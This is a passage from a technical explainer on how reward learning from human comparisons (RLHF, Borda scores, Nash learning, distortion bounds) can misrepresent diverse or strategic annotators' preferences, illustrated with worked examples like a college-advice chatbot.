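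Even a cleverer method can't always recover average utility from the same comparisons. Suppose that in one town the aid information raises utility by 3 units for half the users and lowers it by 1 for the other half, for an average change of +1. In another town it raises utility by 1 for half the users and lowers it by 3 for the other half, for an average change of −1. The aid information wins 50% of comparisons in both towns, so any method that uses only the comparisons will be wrong in at least one of them, as with the health service and the copy-editing service.

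The problem remains when choices are noisy. With a precision of 1, an answer worth 20 to a fifth of users and −0.51 to the rest wins half its comparisons, the same as an answer that makes no difference to anyone. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that with just two kinds of annotator and two answers, the learned rewards can be arbitrarily far from the average rewards. They note that comparing enough different answers can make the averages identifiable under further assumptions, because win rates across many answers give more information about the mix of annotators than a single win rate does.

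### Near-duplicate answers

Borda scores depend on the rival answers, so they also depend on how many versions of each rival are in the data. For example, a chatbot might have three answers to a question about preparing for college, one on campus visits, one on financial aid and one on application essays. The well-off 80% of users rank them in that order. The other 20% put aid first, essays second and visits last. Campus visits then have a Borda score of 80%, aid 60% and essays 10%.

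Adding three paraphrases of the essay answer raises aid's score to 84%, because everyone ranks aid above all four essay answers, while the score for campus visits stays at 80%. Aid now has the highest reward, although nobody has changed their mind. Adding three paraphrases of the campus-visit answer instead would have lowered aid's score to 36%.

Language models write most of the answers that annotators compare, and Halpern and colleagues point out that these answers tend to repeat a few ideas in different words. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard fit isn't robust to near-duplicates and propose a weighted version. They represent answers as points in space and weight each one by the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other answer in the data. A group of paraphrases together then has about as much weight as one answer would alone.

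Procaccia and colleagues tried this on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". The language model GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the original data, the standard fit gave descriptions of romance the highest average reward. After the researchers added near-duplicates, the standard fit put art first, while the weighted fit barely changed. The experiment shows that the effect can occur with realistic text, but the annotators were simulated, and the researchers say the result doesn't show how common the effect is.

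The weighted fit also depends on how someone chooses to measure the distance between answers. And greater robustness doesn't necessarily mean higher average utility. In the example above, weighting would rank campus visits first again, which could well be worse on average because the low-income students gain so much from the aid answer.

### Rewards that reverse a unanimous preference

Social choice theorists, who study voting mathematically, judge voting rules by axioms, conditions that a reasonable rule should satisfy. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two of them to reward learning. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers A to B, then A gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority's preferences on all pairs form a ranking, the rewards follow that ranking.

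Borda scores satisfy the first axiom, because anyone who prefers B to some third option must also prefer A to it. They violate the second, as answers A, B and C showed earlier. But real reward models can't choose a separate score for every answer. They calculate scores from features of the text, and Ge and colleagues prove that this can break even Pareto optimality. They study linear rewards, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results, as the last layer of a reward model typically does. Fitting the weights with the Bradley–Terry loss, or with any other convex loss of the usual kind, can violate both axioms. (The published proof contains a wrong value, which Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, say is correctable.)

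Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain why in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, using an example that needs only one user. Suppose the reward depends on how detailed and how warm an answer is, and this user cares twice as much about warmth as about detail. The first answer is one unit more detailed than the second and equally warm. The third is 0.1 units warmer and 0.1 units less detailed than the second. The user therefore likes the first answer best, the third next and the second least.

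A linear reward would reproduce this order if there were no limit on the size of its weights. If the squares of the two weights must add up to 1, the best fit puts a weight of about 1.00 on detail and 0.06 on warmth, because two of the three comparisons are mainly about detail. The third answer then scores about −0.09 and the second scores 0, which reverses the user's preference. The reversal adds little to the loss because the two answers are similar.

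Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit on the weights to a budget. Disagreement among users has a similar effect even when no one imposes a limit, because a large reward gap on a disputed pair increases the loss whichever answer it favours. The fit uses most of the budget on comparisons that are frequent or involve large feature differences, and it can get a unanimous but minor preference wrong.

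Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality can still fail with more flexible rewards, including polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks of any fixed width. They restore Pareto optimality for linear rewards by changing the data so that the differences between compared answers are the same size and point in every direction equally often. This setting is idealised, and pairwise majority consistency can still fail in it.

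Hollender and Kraiczy acknowledge that large groups of annotators rarely agree unanimously, but they think the axiom matters more when a developer trains on a few written principles and treats each as a voter. A violation could then mean that the reward favours an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic. The proofs rely on specially constructed cases and don't show how often violations happen. Nasipuri and colleagues offer some evidence from a real dataset with labels from individual annotators, where their method reduced violations of unanimous and majority preferences by 16.12% compared with a linear Bradley–Terry fit. Most violations remained, since it may be impossible for any linear reward to produce the rankings the axioms require.

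### One label per pair

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why RLHF produces useful chatbots despite failing these axioms. Developers usually pay for only one label per pair of answers, so every win rate in the data is either 0 or 100%. Xiao and colleagues prove that if each pair of answers to a prompt has exactly one label, an unrestricted fit satisfies pairwise majority consistency. The fit also gives the highest reward to any answer that beats all the others, which is called Condorcet consistency.

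The proof is correct, but its "majority" on each pair is just the one person who happened to label it. Even under this assumption, the fit can violate Pareto optimality, and it doesn't guarantee that an answer most annotators rank first will come first. Xiao and colleagues themselves call the consistency of RLHF in practice "largely incidental", a by-product of the cost of labels.

Reward models also apply what they learn from one prompt to similar prompts. Suppose there are thousands of pairs in which only one response includes aid information, and a different student labels each pair. Even with one label per pair, about 80% of the labels will go against the aid information, so the reward model will learn something close to the original −1.39.

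For pairs with several labels, Xiao and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote first and fitting the reward to the results. This ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. With complete rankings and an unrestricted reward, it satisfies all the axioms above. But it makes things worse for the low-income students, because their 20% of the vote disappears from the data and the fitted gap keeps growing until a penalty on large scores or the end of training stops it.

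A more detailed reward model has its own drawbacks. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) studies embeddings, the lists of numbers that a reward model uses to represent answers. Two answers with the same embedding must get the same score, so a coarse embedding loses real differences between answers. A finer embedding can expose disagreements that no set of scores fits.

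Suppose one third of users rank three answers in the order A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a win rate of two thirds. Fitting each win rate requires a score gap of $\ln 2$, or 0.69. The gaps around the cycle must sum to zero, but these sum to 2.08, so no scores can fit all three win rates. An embedding that merges A and C hides the cycle, but it predicts that C beats A 50% of the time, when the true rate is two thirds.

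Dong and colleagues prove that the total error splits into these two parts. In their experiments on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgements of chatbot answers, the total was often lowest for an embedding of intermediate size. They also show that training the embedding and the reward together doesn't guarantee finding that size. Their error measures how well the scores predict win rates, so a smaller error doesn't necessarily mean higher average utility. An embedding of the answers also can't supply a student's income.

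### Estimating a range of utilities

A reward model without access to the hidden context might still detect that something is missing. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of utilities for each answer instead of a single score. In one version, the range is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and the chance of choosing $a$ is

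$$P(a\succ b)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An answer that divides users wins a middling share of comparisons against strong and weak rivals alike. A large $s$ fits this pattern, whereas a single score can't. A second version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced utilities.

The estimates also give a measure of how much hidden context there is in a dataset:

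$$r^2=\frac{\text{variance of }\mu\text{ across answers}}{\text{variance of }\mu\text{ across answers}+\text{average of }s^2}.$$

This explained variance is 1 if the answers account for all the variation in utility, and lower if hidden context accounts for some of it.

To test the method, the researchers used an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The prompts in the two halves differed enough to reveal to a reward model which standard applied. To hide the standard, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They then trained reward models based on Llama-2-7B. With the bell-curve version, the explained variance was 0.89 for helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the mixture, so the method detected the conflict.

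They also collected 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe answer and one harmful one. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful answer higher, and how often it agreed with annotators about which answer to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

| Reward model | Harmful answer scored higher (%) | Accuracy on helpfulness (%) |
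|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels only | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Standard, harmlessness labels only | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Standard, mixed labels | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Ten-value version, mixed labels | 32.1 | 66.2 |
| Same, scored by a near-worst case | 13.4 | 66.2 |

In the last row, each answer is scored by the 1st percentile of its estimated utilities, so a harmful answer that is very helpful by one standard and terrible by the other scores badly. This reduced the error rate from the standard model's 25.1% to 13.4%, but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two percentage points. All of the benefit came from the pessimistic scoring, since without it the ten-value version did worse than the standard model.

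These are early results from a small model, and half the data had machine-written labels. The researchers only scored existing answers and didn't train a chatbot on the new reward. They also had to hide the labelling standard deliberately, because the prompt mostly revealed it in the original dataset, where the standard model therefore had less of a problem.

Pessimism suits jailbreaks because developers worry about the worst case. It would do harm in the college example, where the near-worst utility of the aid information is −1, compared with 0 for leaving it out, so the pessimistic score also rejects it. Using the mean doesn't help, because the bell-curve version must assign a lower mean to an answer that wins 20% of its comparisons with another. A developer can use the method to detect that users disagree about aid information, but not to learn that the information is worth 3.2 units on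 average. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that people examine the answers with the widest ranges, and a developer who did this might well ask which users made up the 20%.

### Separate rewards for different users

Later work goes further in representing disagreement instead of averaging it away. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that fit a separate reward model to each group of annotators. They also describe methods that fit a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the observed win rates, without defining groups in advance. In the college example, the set could contain one model that scores answers lower for including the aid information, with a weight of 80%, and one that scores them higher, with a weight of 20%. The chatbot could then offer both versions or choose the one that suits the user. Other methods estimate a reward for each user from a few choices.

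Asking each annotator two questions instead of one also helps, because it shows which choices go together. If the students who want aid information also want advice on campus jobs, they are probably a distinct group. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions about how rewards depend on an answer's features, two comparisons per annotator are enough to work out the full mix of user types, while one is not.

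Personalisation suits the college chatbot unusually well. Each student can get a different answer, so the developer doesn't need to know that the aid information is worth 20 units to some and −1 to others. But the chatbot has to learn who needs the information, and a student who has never heard of the Pell Grant may not pick answers that mention it. Halpern and colleagues also repeat the concern that personalised systems can narrow what people read and reinforce what they already think. And when the chatbot has no information about a student, its default answer has to serve both groups. To choose that answer well, the developer needs to know that one gain of 20 outweighs four losses of 1.

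## A minority with much to gain: how much average utility comparisons can lose

A developer who has only comparisons can't tell whether one gain of 20 outweighs four losses of 1, but there may be a limit to how much average utility can be lost as a result. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) derive that limit in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They assume that each user follows a personal Bradley–Terry model, with utilities between 0 and 1, and that all users have the same choice precision β. Users' utilities can otherwise differ in any way.

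Distortion measures this loss. It is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that a method achieves. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 5 means that users may get only a fifth of the best achievable average utility. The method has access to unlimited comparisons, so the loss doesn't come from a shortage of data.

### Ties between unequal options

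Suppose β is 10 and users compare option a with many others. For 31.6% of users, a is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0. For the rest, a is worth 0 and everything else is worth 0.1.

| | Minority (31.6%) | Majority (68.4%) | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of a | 1 | 0 | 0.316 |
| Utility of any other option | 0 | 0.1 | 0.068 |
| Chance of choosing a over another option | 99.995% | 26.9% | 50% |

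On average, *a* is worth 4.6 times as much as any other option, yet it wins only half its comparisons. Comparisons between two of the other options also split 50–50, because every user values those two equally, so all the data look like coin tosses. With 100 options, a method that picks at random chooses *a* once in 100 times and achieves an average utility of 0.071, compared with 0.316 for always picking *a*.

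This happens because the logistic function is steep near zero and flat further out. The majority's gap of 0.1 moves their choices 23 percentage points away from 50%. The minority's gap is ten times as large but moves their choices only 50 points, because nobody can choose a more than 100% of the time. Per unit of utility, the majority has 4.6 times as much influence on the win rate, which exactly cancels a's advantage. If the curve were a straight line, the win rate would depend only on the difference in average utility, and a would win easily. Halpern and colleagues note that any nonlinear curve can hide differences in average utility.

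Comparisons can favor the wrong option even without the precise balance between groups that an exact tie requires. With these utilities, a has the higher average whenever the minority exceeds 9.1% of users, but it loses most of its comparisons until the minority reaches 31.6%. If the minority is 20%, for example, a's average utility is 2.5 times that of the other options, yet it wins only 42% of its comparisons.

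### The best guarantee any method can give

The loss grows slightly if the majority cares even less. When the other options are worth only 0.01 to the majority, a minority of 4.8% is enough to produce the ties, and a is worth 5.0 times as much as the rest. In the limit, the majority's choices lie on the steepest part of the curve, where the win rate changes by β/4 per unit of utility. The minority's gap of 1 changes it by σ(β) − ½. Dividing the first number by the second gives the largest difference that ties can hide:

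$$D(\beta)=\frac{\beta/4}{\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12}=\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

For large β the last fraction is close to 1, so the bound is about β/2.

| β | Chance of choosing an option worth 0 over one worth 1 | D(β) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 |
| 20 | 0.0000002% | 10.00 |

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below D(β) when there are many options. The number of options matters because a method that guesses between only two would find option a 50% of the time.

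Several comparisons per user can break the ties. Someone who has chosen a over one option probably belongs to the minority. If users' errors are independent, that person will choose a over a second option 73% of the time. The corresponding figure for any other option is 50%, because choosing it once doesn't help predict whether the user will choose it again. A method could use this difference to identify a.

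Neither RLHF nor the usual voting rules look for such patterns. Gölz and colleagues show that D(β) remains a lower limit for any method that picks an option with probability at most one divided by the number of options if that option loses to every other by majority. The proof makes the other options slightly more valuable to the majority, so that option a narrowly loses all its comparisons. Most voting rules that theorists recommend avoid such losers, which in this case excludes the best option.

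The bound is still reassuring next to older results about voters who never make mistakes, where even the best randomised rule can lose a factor that grows with the square root of the number of options, as in Zhao and colleagues' result about one user's prompts. A chatbot can give almost unlimited answers, so such a bound is of little use. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2025) avoids the problem differently, by assuming that utilities are a weighted sum of an answer's features. Its bounds depend on the number of features, so adding duplicate answers doesn't make them worse.

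### What RLHF can lose

Without a limit on how far the policy may move from the starting model, RLHF always gives the answer with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion in this case is at least about β for large β, and at most D(β) squared. For a β of 10, the distortion is between 8 and 25 by their formulas, compared with 5 for the best possible method.

RLHF can do worse than D(β) because it judges options by how they do against common rivals, and ties with a rival can hide a difference twice. Here is an example with a β of 10:

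| | Option a | Option b | Option c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 4.8% of users | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility for 4.3% of users | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Utility for everyone else | 0 | 0 | just over 0.01 |
| Average utility | 0.076 | 0.048 | 0.010 |

Option a ties with b, and c narrowly beats b. If nearly all comparisons involve b, then c has the highest Borda score and RLHF picks it. Yet a has 8 times the average utility of c and would beat c in 52% of direct comparisons.

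The loss can be far larger when a KL limit keeps the policy close to the starting model. Gölz and colleagues show this with another three-option example, again with a β of 10:

| | Answer a | Answer b | Answer c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 1 user in 2,200 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility for everyone else | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average utility | 0.1 | 0.00045 | 0.9995 |
| Wins per 10,000 comparisons with c | 3.5 | 5.0 | – |

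Answer c is by far the best, and both a and b almost always lose to it. Answer b beats c slightly more often than a does, because b's few supporters nearly always choose it over c. In direct comparisons, a beats b 73% of the time. But if the data contain c about 22,000 times as often as a or b, the comparisons between a and b hardly affect the fit, and b gets a higher reward than a.

This does no harm if the policy can move freely, because c gets the highest reward of all. But suppose the starting model gives a and b equally often and almost never gives c. The KL limit then prevents the policy from moving far enough to favor c, so the choice is between a and b. RLHF trains the policy to give b, which is worth 220 times less than a. This factor grows exponentially with β and is about 22,000 at a β of 15. DPO has the same problem. If developers also choose the two answers in each pair together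 instead of drawing them independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit, even for a fixed β.

The three-answer example is extreme, however. For training to favour b over a by even 10 to 1, the KL weight would have to be about 0.125, which would also multiply the odds of c against b by more than $10^{26}$. The example therefore requires a starting model that is practically incapable of writing c, the answer that dominates the comparison data.

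Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, confirm that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers. They study a version of RLHF that caps the rewards. In a representative range of KL limits, its distortion is roughly β times B, where B is an upper bound on the logarithm of how over-represented an answer is in the comparisons relative to the starting model. When the compared answers are drawn from the starting model itself, the distortion is at most proportional to β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. According to a lay summary of their paper, RLHF doesn't usually break down just because users have diverse preferences.

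This substantially corrects the exponential result. It also suggests that developers should collect comparisons on their own model's answers and be careful with reward models trained on other models' answers, such as the one reused in the Rufus-Air recipe.

### Nash learning from human feedback

In 2024, Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, a method that doesn't need a reward. It treats training as a game between two players, who each choose a policy. Both policies answer the same prompt, a random user picks the better answer, and the loser gives the winner a point. Each player looks for the policy that does best against the strongest possible opponent. The rules are the same for both, so there is always a policy that at least breaks even, on average, against every other. When both players use such a policy, neither can gain by switching, which game theorists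 call a Nash equilibrium. Developers approximate it by self-play, training the policy against opponents derived from its own earlier versions.

If one answer beats each of the others by majority, Nash learning without a KL limit always gives that answer. In the earlier example, it would therefore choose A, which a majority preferred to each rival, even though B had the highest Borda score. If the majorities form a cycle, the policy has to randomise. Suppose 60% of users prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 80% prefer C to A. The equilibrium is to give A a third of the time, B half the time and C a sixth of the time. Against an opponent who always gives A, B loses by 20 points and C wins by 60, so the losses and gains cancel because half of 20 equals a sixth of 60. Voting theorists call such a distribution a maximal lottery, an idea that Germain Kreweras proposed in 1965.

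Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning has a distortion of exactly D(β), so no method can give a better guarantee from one comparison per user. The proof is short. Write $s$ for $\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12$. For any user and any two answers with utilities $u$ and $v$,

$$\sigma\big(\beta(u-v)\big)-\tfrac12\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{4}\,u-s\,v.$$

If the first answer is better, its win rate is above 50% by at most β/4 times the gap, because the curve is steepest at zero. If it is worse, its win rate is below 50% by at least $s$ times the gap, because the curve lies below the straight line from its midpoint to its lower end. Since $s$ is never larger than β/4, the inequality holds in both cases.

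Now let the first answer come from the Nash policy and the second from the best allowed policy, and average over users and answers. The Nash policy doesn't lose to any allowed policy, so the left side is at least zero. This gives

$$0\le\frac{\beta}{4}\,U_{\text{Nash}}-s\,U_{\text{best}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{U_{\text{best}}}{U_{\text{Nash}}}\le\frac{\beta/4}{s}=D(\beta).$$

A KL limit makes no difference, because the best policy within the limit is one of the opponents that the Nash policy must at least tie. How often each pair appears in the data doesn't matter either. The proof for RLHF has to use the inequality twice, first to compare the chosen answer with common rivals and then to compare the best answer with the same rivals, so its upper bound is D(β) squared.

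The guarantee doesn't protect the students in the college example. Suppose well-off students get 1 unit of utility from the version without aid information, low-income students get 20 from the version with it, and neither group gets anything from the other version. The aid version averages 4 units and the other 0.8. With a choice precision of 1, the aid version wins 42% of comparisons, so Nash learning without a KL limit never gives it, and students get a fifth of the possible average. If we rescale the utilities to run from 0 to 1, β is 20 and the guarantee allows a tenfold loss, twice the fivefold loss here.

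Nash learning also has practical drawbacks. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that when no answer beats all the others by majority, the policy must randomise even without a KL limit. Two people who ask the same question may then get contradictory answers. That is fine for birthday poems, but a developer would struggle to defend it for advice about drug doses. Exact copies of an answer only share its probability, but Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies, however similar, can change the lottery over answers.

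Another drawback of Nash learning is that it produces no scores. A developer can use a reward model to pick the best of 64 answers, or share the model with others. A pairwise preference model can only compare two answers at a time, and if its preferences form a cycle, there may be no best answer.

The guarantee also gets weaker as annotators get more careful, because fewer mistakes give less information about how strong their preferences are. If annotators choose an option worth 0 over one worth 1 in 1% of cases, the guarantee is 2.34, which Gölz and colleagues call quite reasonable for a worst case. If they do so in 0.1% of cases, it weakens to 3.46.

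### Putting different people on one scale

These results all assume that we can compare one person's utility with another's, which economists call interpersonal comparison of utility. In the first example, the minority values option a at 1, has a precision of 10 and chooses option a 99.995% of the time. They would make exactly the same choices if they valued it at 0.1 and had a precision of 100. The average utility of option a would then be 0.032, less than half that of the other options, and picking it would be a mistake.

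Gölz and colleagues exclude this possibility by giving everyone the same β. In effect, they measure how much people care by how consistently they choose, so a decisive person counts for more than a hesitant one with just as much at stake. The assumption could easily fail, for example if low-income students have less time to read the answers than well-off students.

Another common approach is to give everyone's utilities the same range, with 0 for the person's worst option and 1 for the best. This also reverses the example, because the majority would then value every option except a at 1, so those options would average 0.684 and a would average 0.316. Equal ranges give everyone a similar say, but they treat a student who could lose a college place like one who has to skip a paragraph. More comparisons won't show which scale is right. That is a moral choice, although facts about what is at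 stake for each group should inform it.

To justify adding up utilities, *The Sign Estimator* (2025) appeals to a theorem that derives such a sum from widely accepted axioms. John Harsanyi's original version assumes that each person and society as a whole satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everybody is. Society's utility must then be a weighted sum of people's utilities. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights, so it doesn't put people on a common scale. It also concerns utilities over lotteries, while *The Sign Estimator* acknowledges that its own utilities, like those revealed by annotators' choices, are over outcomes known with certainty.

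Distortion also depends on where zero is on the utility scale. If every answer gave everybody 1 extra unit of utility, all choices would stay the same, but the averages in the first example would be 1.316 and 1.068. The ratio would fall from 4.6 to 1.2, while the difference would still be 0.248. A distortion of 5 is alarming only if zero means a worthless answer. For an assistant that everyone already finds very useful, the proportional loss is much smaller.

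### Distortion among coffee drinkers

Real populations may be much easier to serve than the ones in these proofs. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) measured distortion on 3,369 people's ratings of the same four coffees from the Great American Coffee Taste Test. The researchers treated the rescaled ratings as utilities, simulated one comparison per person, and calculated how well each method served people who weren't in its training data.

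The experiments cover everyone together and groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. For each group, distortion compares the method with the best single policy for that group alone, within the same KL limit. The table shows the average distortion for the group that fared worst. The simulated comparisons in these runs contained no errors, and the theory has no guarantee for that case.

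| Method | Worst-group distortion |
|---|---|
| Nash learning | 1.28 |
| Same coffee probabilities for everyone, all equal | 1.12 |
| Policy that depends on the user's groups | 1.08 |

Under Nash learning, even the worst-served group got about 78% of what was possible. With a β of 4, the figure for Nash learning was 1.27. But choosing a coffee at random served that group better, because Nash learning raised overall average utility but lowered it for several groups.

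The last row shows a method Brodkey and colleagues developed for systems that know something about their users. It keeps a separate lottery for each group and gives each person a weighted mixture of the lotteries for the groups they belong to. Each comparison a person makes updates the lotteries for all their groups, so the data needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, though it also grows as the smallest group shrinks. The D(β) guarantee holds for each group separately.

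The guarantee is much better for groups whose members largely agree. Brodkey and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a group's loss is at most D(β) − 1 times the gap between the average utility members would get from their personal favourites and the average they get from the best single policy. Suppose these averages are 0.72 and 0.70, and β is 4.6. The loss is then at most 0.027, so the distortion is at most 1.04. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite and the KL limit lets the policy provide it, distortion approaches 1. In the first example, a developer who could see which users belonged to the minority could give everyone their favourite and raise average utility from 0.316 to 0.384.

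The coffee results are encouraging, but they don't show how much chatbot users lose. Little is at stake for anyone in choosing a coffee, so the data probably contain no group with far more at stake than the rest. The researchers also assumed that one person's high rating was worth as much as another's, and they chose the groups partly by looking at the data. They didn't test RLHF. Their only study of chatbot answers used 1,497 synthetic respondents, created by having the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 play people of different ages and backgrounds. In that study, worst-group distortion was 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.07 for the policy that depends on groups.

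### Choosing whose comparisons to collect

Developers can also decide whom to ask. The language models that supply preference labels imitate some people better than others. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, study how to spend a limited number of human labels when a model fills in the rest. For each person, they define a "supervision utility" of 1 minus the average squared error of the labels that represent that person. They then choose the next comparison to send to a human by the value of

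$$\text{expected error}\times w_i\times(U_i+\varepsilon)^{\rho-1},$$

where $U_i$ is person $i$'s current supervision utility and $w_i$ a weight that the developer sets. A lower ρ gives more priority to people whom the labels represent badly. In their main setting, ρ is −5 and ε is 0.5, so correcting an error for someone with a supervision utility of 0.7 counts 2.5 times as much as correcting an equal error for someone at 0.9. Three other language models estimate the errors, since the true labels aren't available in advance.

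Ding and colleagues tested this on synthetic preferences. They doubled the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the simulated people and collected true labels for 20% of the comparisons. Policies trained on the resulting data predicted people's preferences better than policies trained on model-written labels alone, closing 75–86% of the gap to policies trained on true labels alone.

This could help a group that a labelling model misunderstands. But "utility" here means the accuracy of someone's labels, not how much the outcomes are worth to them. In the first example, the comparisons would still split 50–50 even if every user's labels were perfectly accurate. A developer who knows that low-income students have more at stake can give them a larger weight, but has to learn this from something other than the comparisons.

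### Chatbot leaderboards

Arena ranks chatbots by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes, so Gölz and colleagues' results apply to it too. A chatbot's average utility is how useful its answers are, on average, across users and prompts. If Arena drew the competing models independently, the top-ranked one could be less useful than another on the list by a factor of about β, but no more than D(β) squared. In fact, Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often, and for some ways of choosing pairs this factor has no upper bound. A specialised model that 5% of users find indispensable could tie with models that are slightly better for everyone else.

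Maximal lotteries would remove some of these problems. Unlike a Bradley–Terry ranking, a maximal lottery always picks the model that beats each of the others by majority, if there is one, and adding exact copies of a model doesn't affect the rest. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, computed a maximal lottery from Arena votes on a set of models from 2025, and it put all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

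However, a maximal lottery can be very sensitive to who votes. In an example from Khalaf and colleagues, English-speaking users prefer model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3 and model 1 to model 3, each by 80% to 20%. Spanish-speaking users agree about the first two pairs but prefer model 3 to model 1 by the same margin. If English speakers cast 51% of the votes, the lottery always picks model 1. If their share falls to 49%, it picks models 1 and 3 about half the time each, and model 2 about 1% of the time.

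Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose a robust lottery, which maximises its lowest win rate across groups of users. When they divided the Arena votes into four groups by the language of the prompt, the robust lottery spread its weight over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. It guaranteed a substantially higher win rate in the worst-served group than the ordinary maximal lottery. These are still win rates, so they don't show how much more useful one model is than another. But people who consult a leaderboard can each choose a different model, so a short list with results for each kind of user is more informative to them than a single ranking.

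## Annotators who misreport their preferences

The annotators discussed so far have been hurried, confused or inconsistent, but they have not tried to mislead anyone. An annotator who knows that their comparisons will help train a chatbot can sometimes get a chatbot they like better by lying. Suppose five annotators compare three answers. Three rank them A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, A, C. An answer gets a point each time an annotator prefers it to another.

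| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| The two B supporters report B, C, A | 6 | 7 | 2 |

The two B supporters make B the winner by pretending to like A least. RLHF ranks answers by Borda score, so an idealised Bradley–Terry fit to the false reports gives B a reward 0.31 higher than A's. A still beats B by three votes to two, because the B supporters lie only about A and C.

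The A supporters can do the same by reporting A, C, B. A then wins with 6 points, but C comes second with 5, although all five annotators like it least. With two annotators on each side, all three answers would tie.

An annotator misreports strategically if they give false answers to bring the trained system closer to what they want. A careless annotator also gives wrong answers, but without trying to influence the system. A saboteur wants the system to fail, so changing the incentives is unlikely to help, and developers need methods that limit the harm from any bad data. An annotator who follows the company's guidelines against their own taste is being honest, since the guidelines define what the developer asked. Developers may be unable to tell from the labels alone which of these is happening.

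### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Changing how votes are counted would not remove the problem. A voting rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if voters may hold any ranking and at least three options can win, a rule that picks a single winner without using chance is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, meaning that the same voter's favourite always wins.

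With only two options, majority voting is strategyproof, because the only possible lie is a vote for the option you like less. A third option makes other lies possible. Gibbard later extended the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to rules that use chance. He showed that the strategyproof ones are lotteries over rules that are each either a dictatorship or a choice between the same two options every time.

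*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows how to turn any vote into an RLHF problem with one prompt, where each candidate becomes a possible answer. An annotator's favourite answer is worth 1 to them, their second choice almost 1, and every other answer almost 0. A strategyproof training method would therefore give us a strategyproof voting rule, so the theorem applies to training methods too.

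With $k$ annotators, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best average utility, even with unlimited data. Suppose each annotator has a different favourite answer but all share the same second choice. Giving everyone the second choice yields an average utility of almost 1. Any annotator's favourite is worth 1 to that annotator and almost nothing to the rest, so its average is about $1/k$, or 0.2 with five annotators. Rules that choose between a fixed pair of answers don't help, because the shared second choice could be any of a huge number of answers. If no answer has negative utility, a developer can reach the $1/k$ limit by picking one annotator at random and giving that person's favourite answer.

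With a thousand annotators, a guarantee of one thousandth is almost worthless. But the example depends on an unusual population, in which everyone has a different favourite but the same second choice. Strategyproofness is also very strict. A developer may accept a method under which lying rarely benefits an annotator, or benefits them very little.

### How much one annotator can change

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that two existing methods for learning from annotators who disagree are open to manipulation. Both fit a separate reward to each annotator. One then maximises the average of these rewards, and the other, MaxMin-RLHF, maximises the lowest.

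In their example for the averaging method, two annotators each care about only one feature, such as detail for one and warmth for the other. Answer a has half a unit of each feature, and answer b has three quarters of a unit of detail and no warmth. If both annotators are honest, a has the higher average and wins, and the annotator who likes detail gets 0.5. If she pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, a appears worthless to her, so b wins and she gets 0.75.

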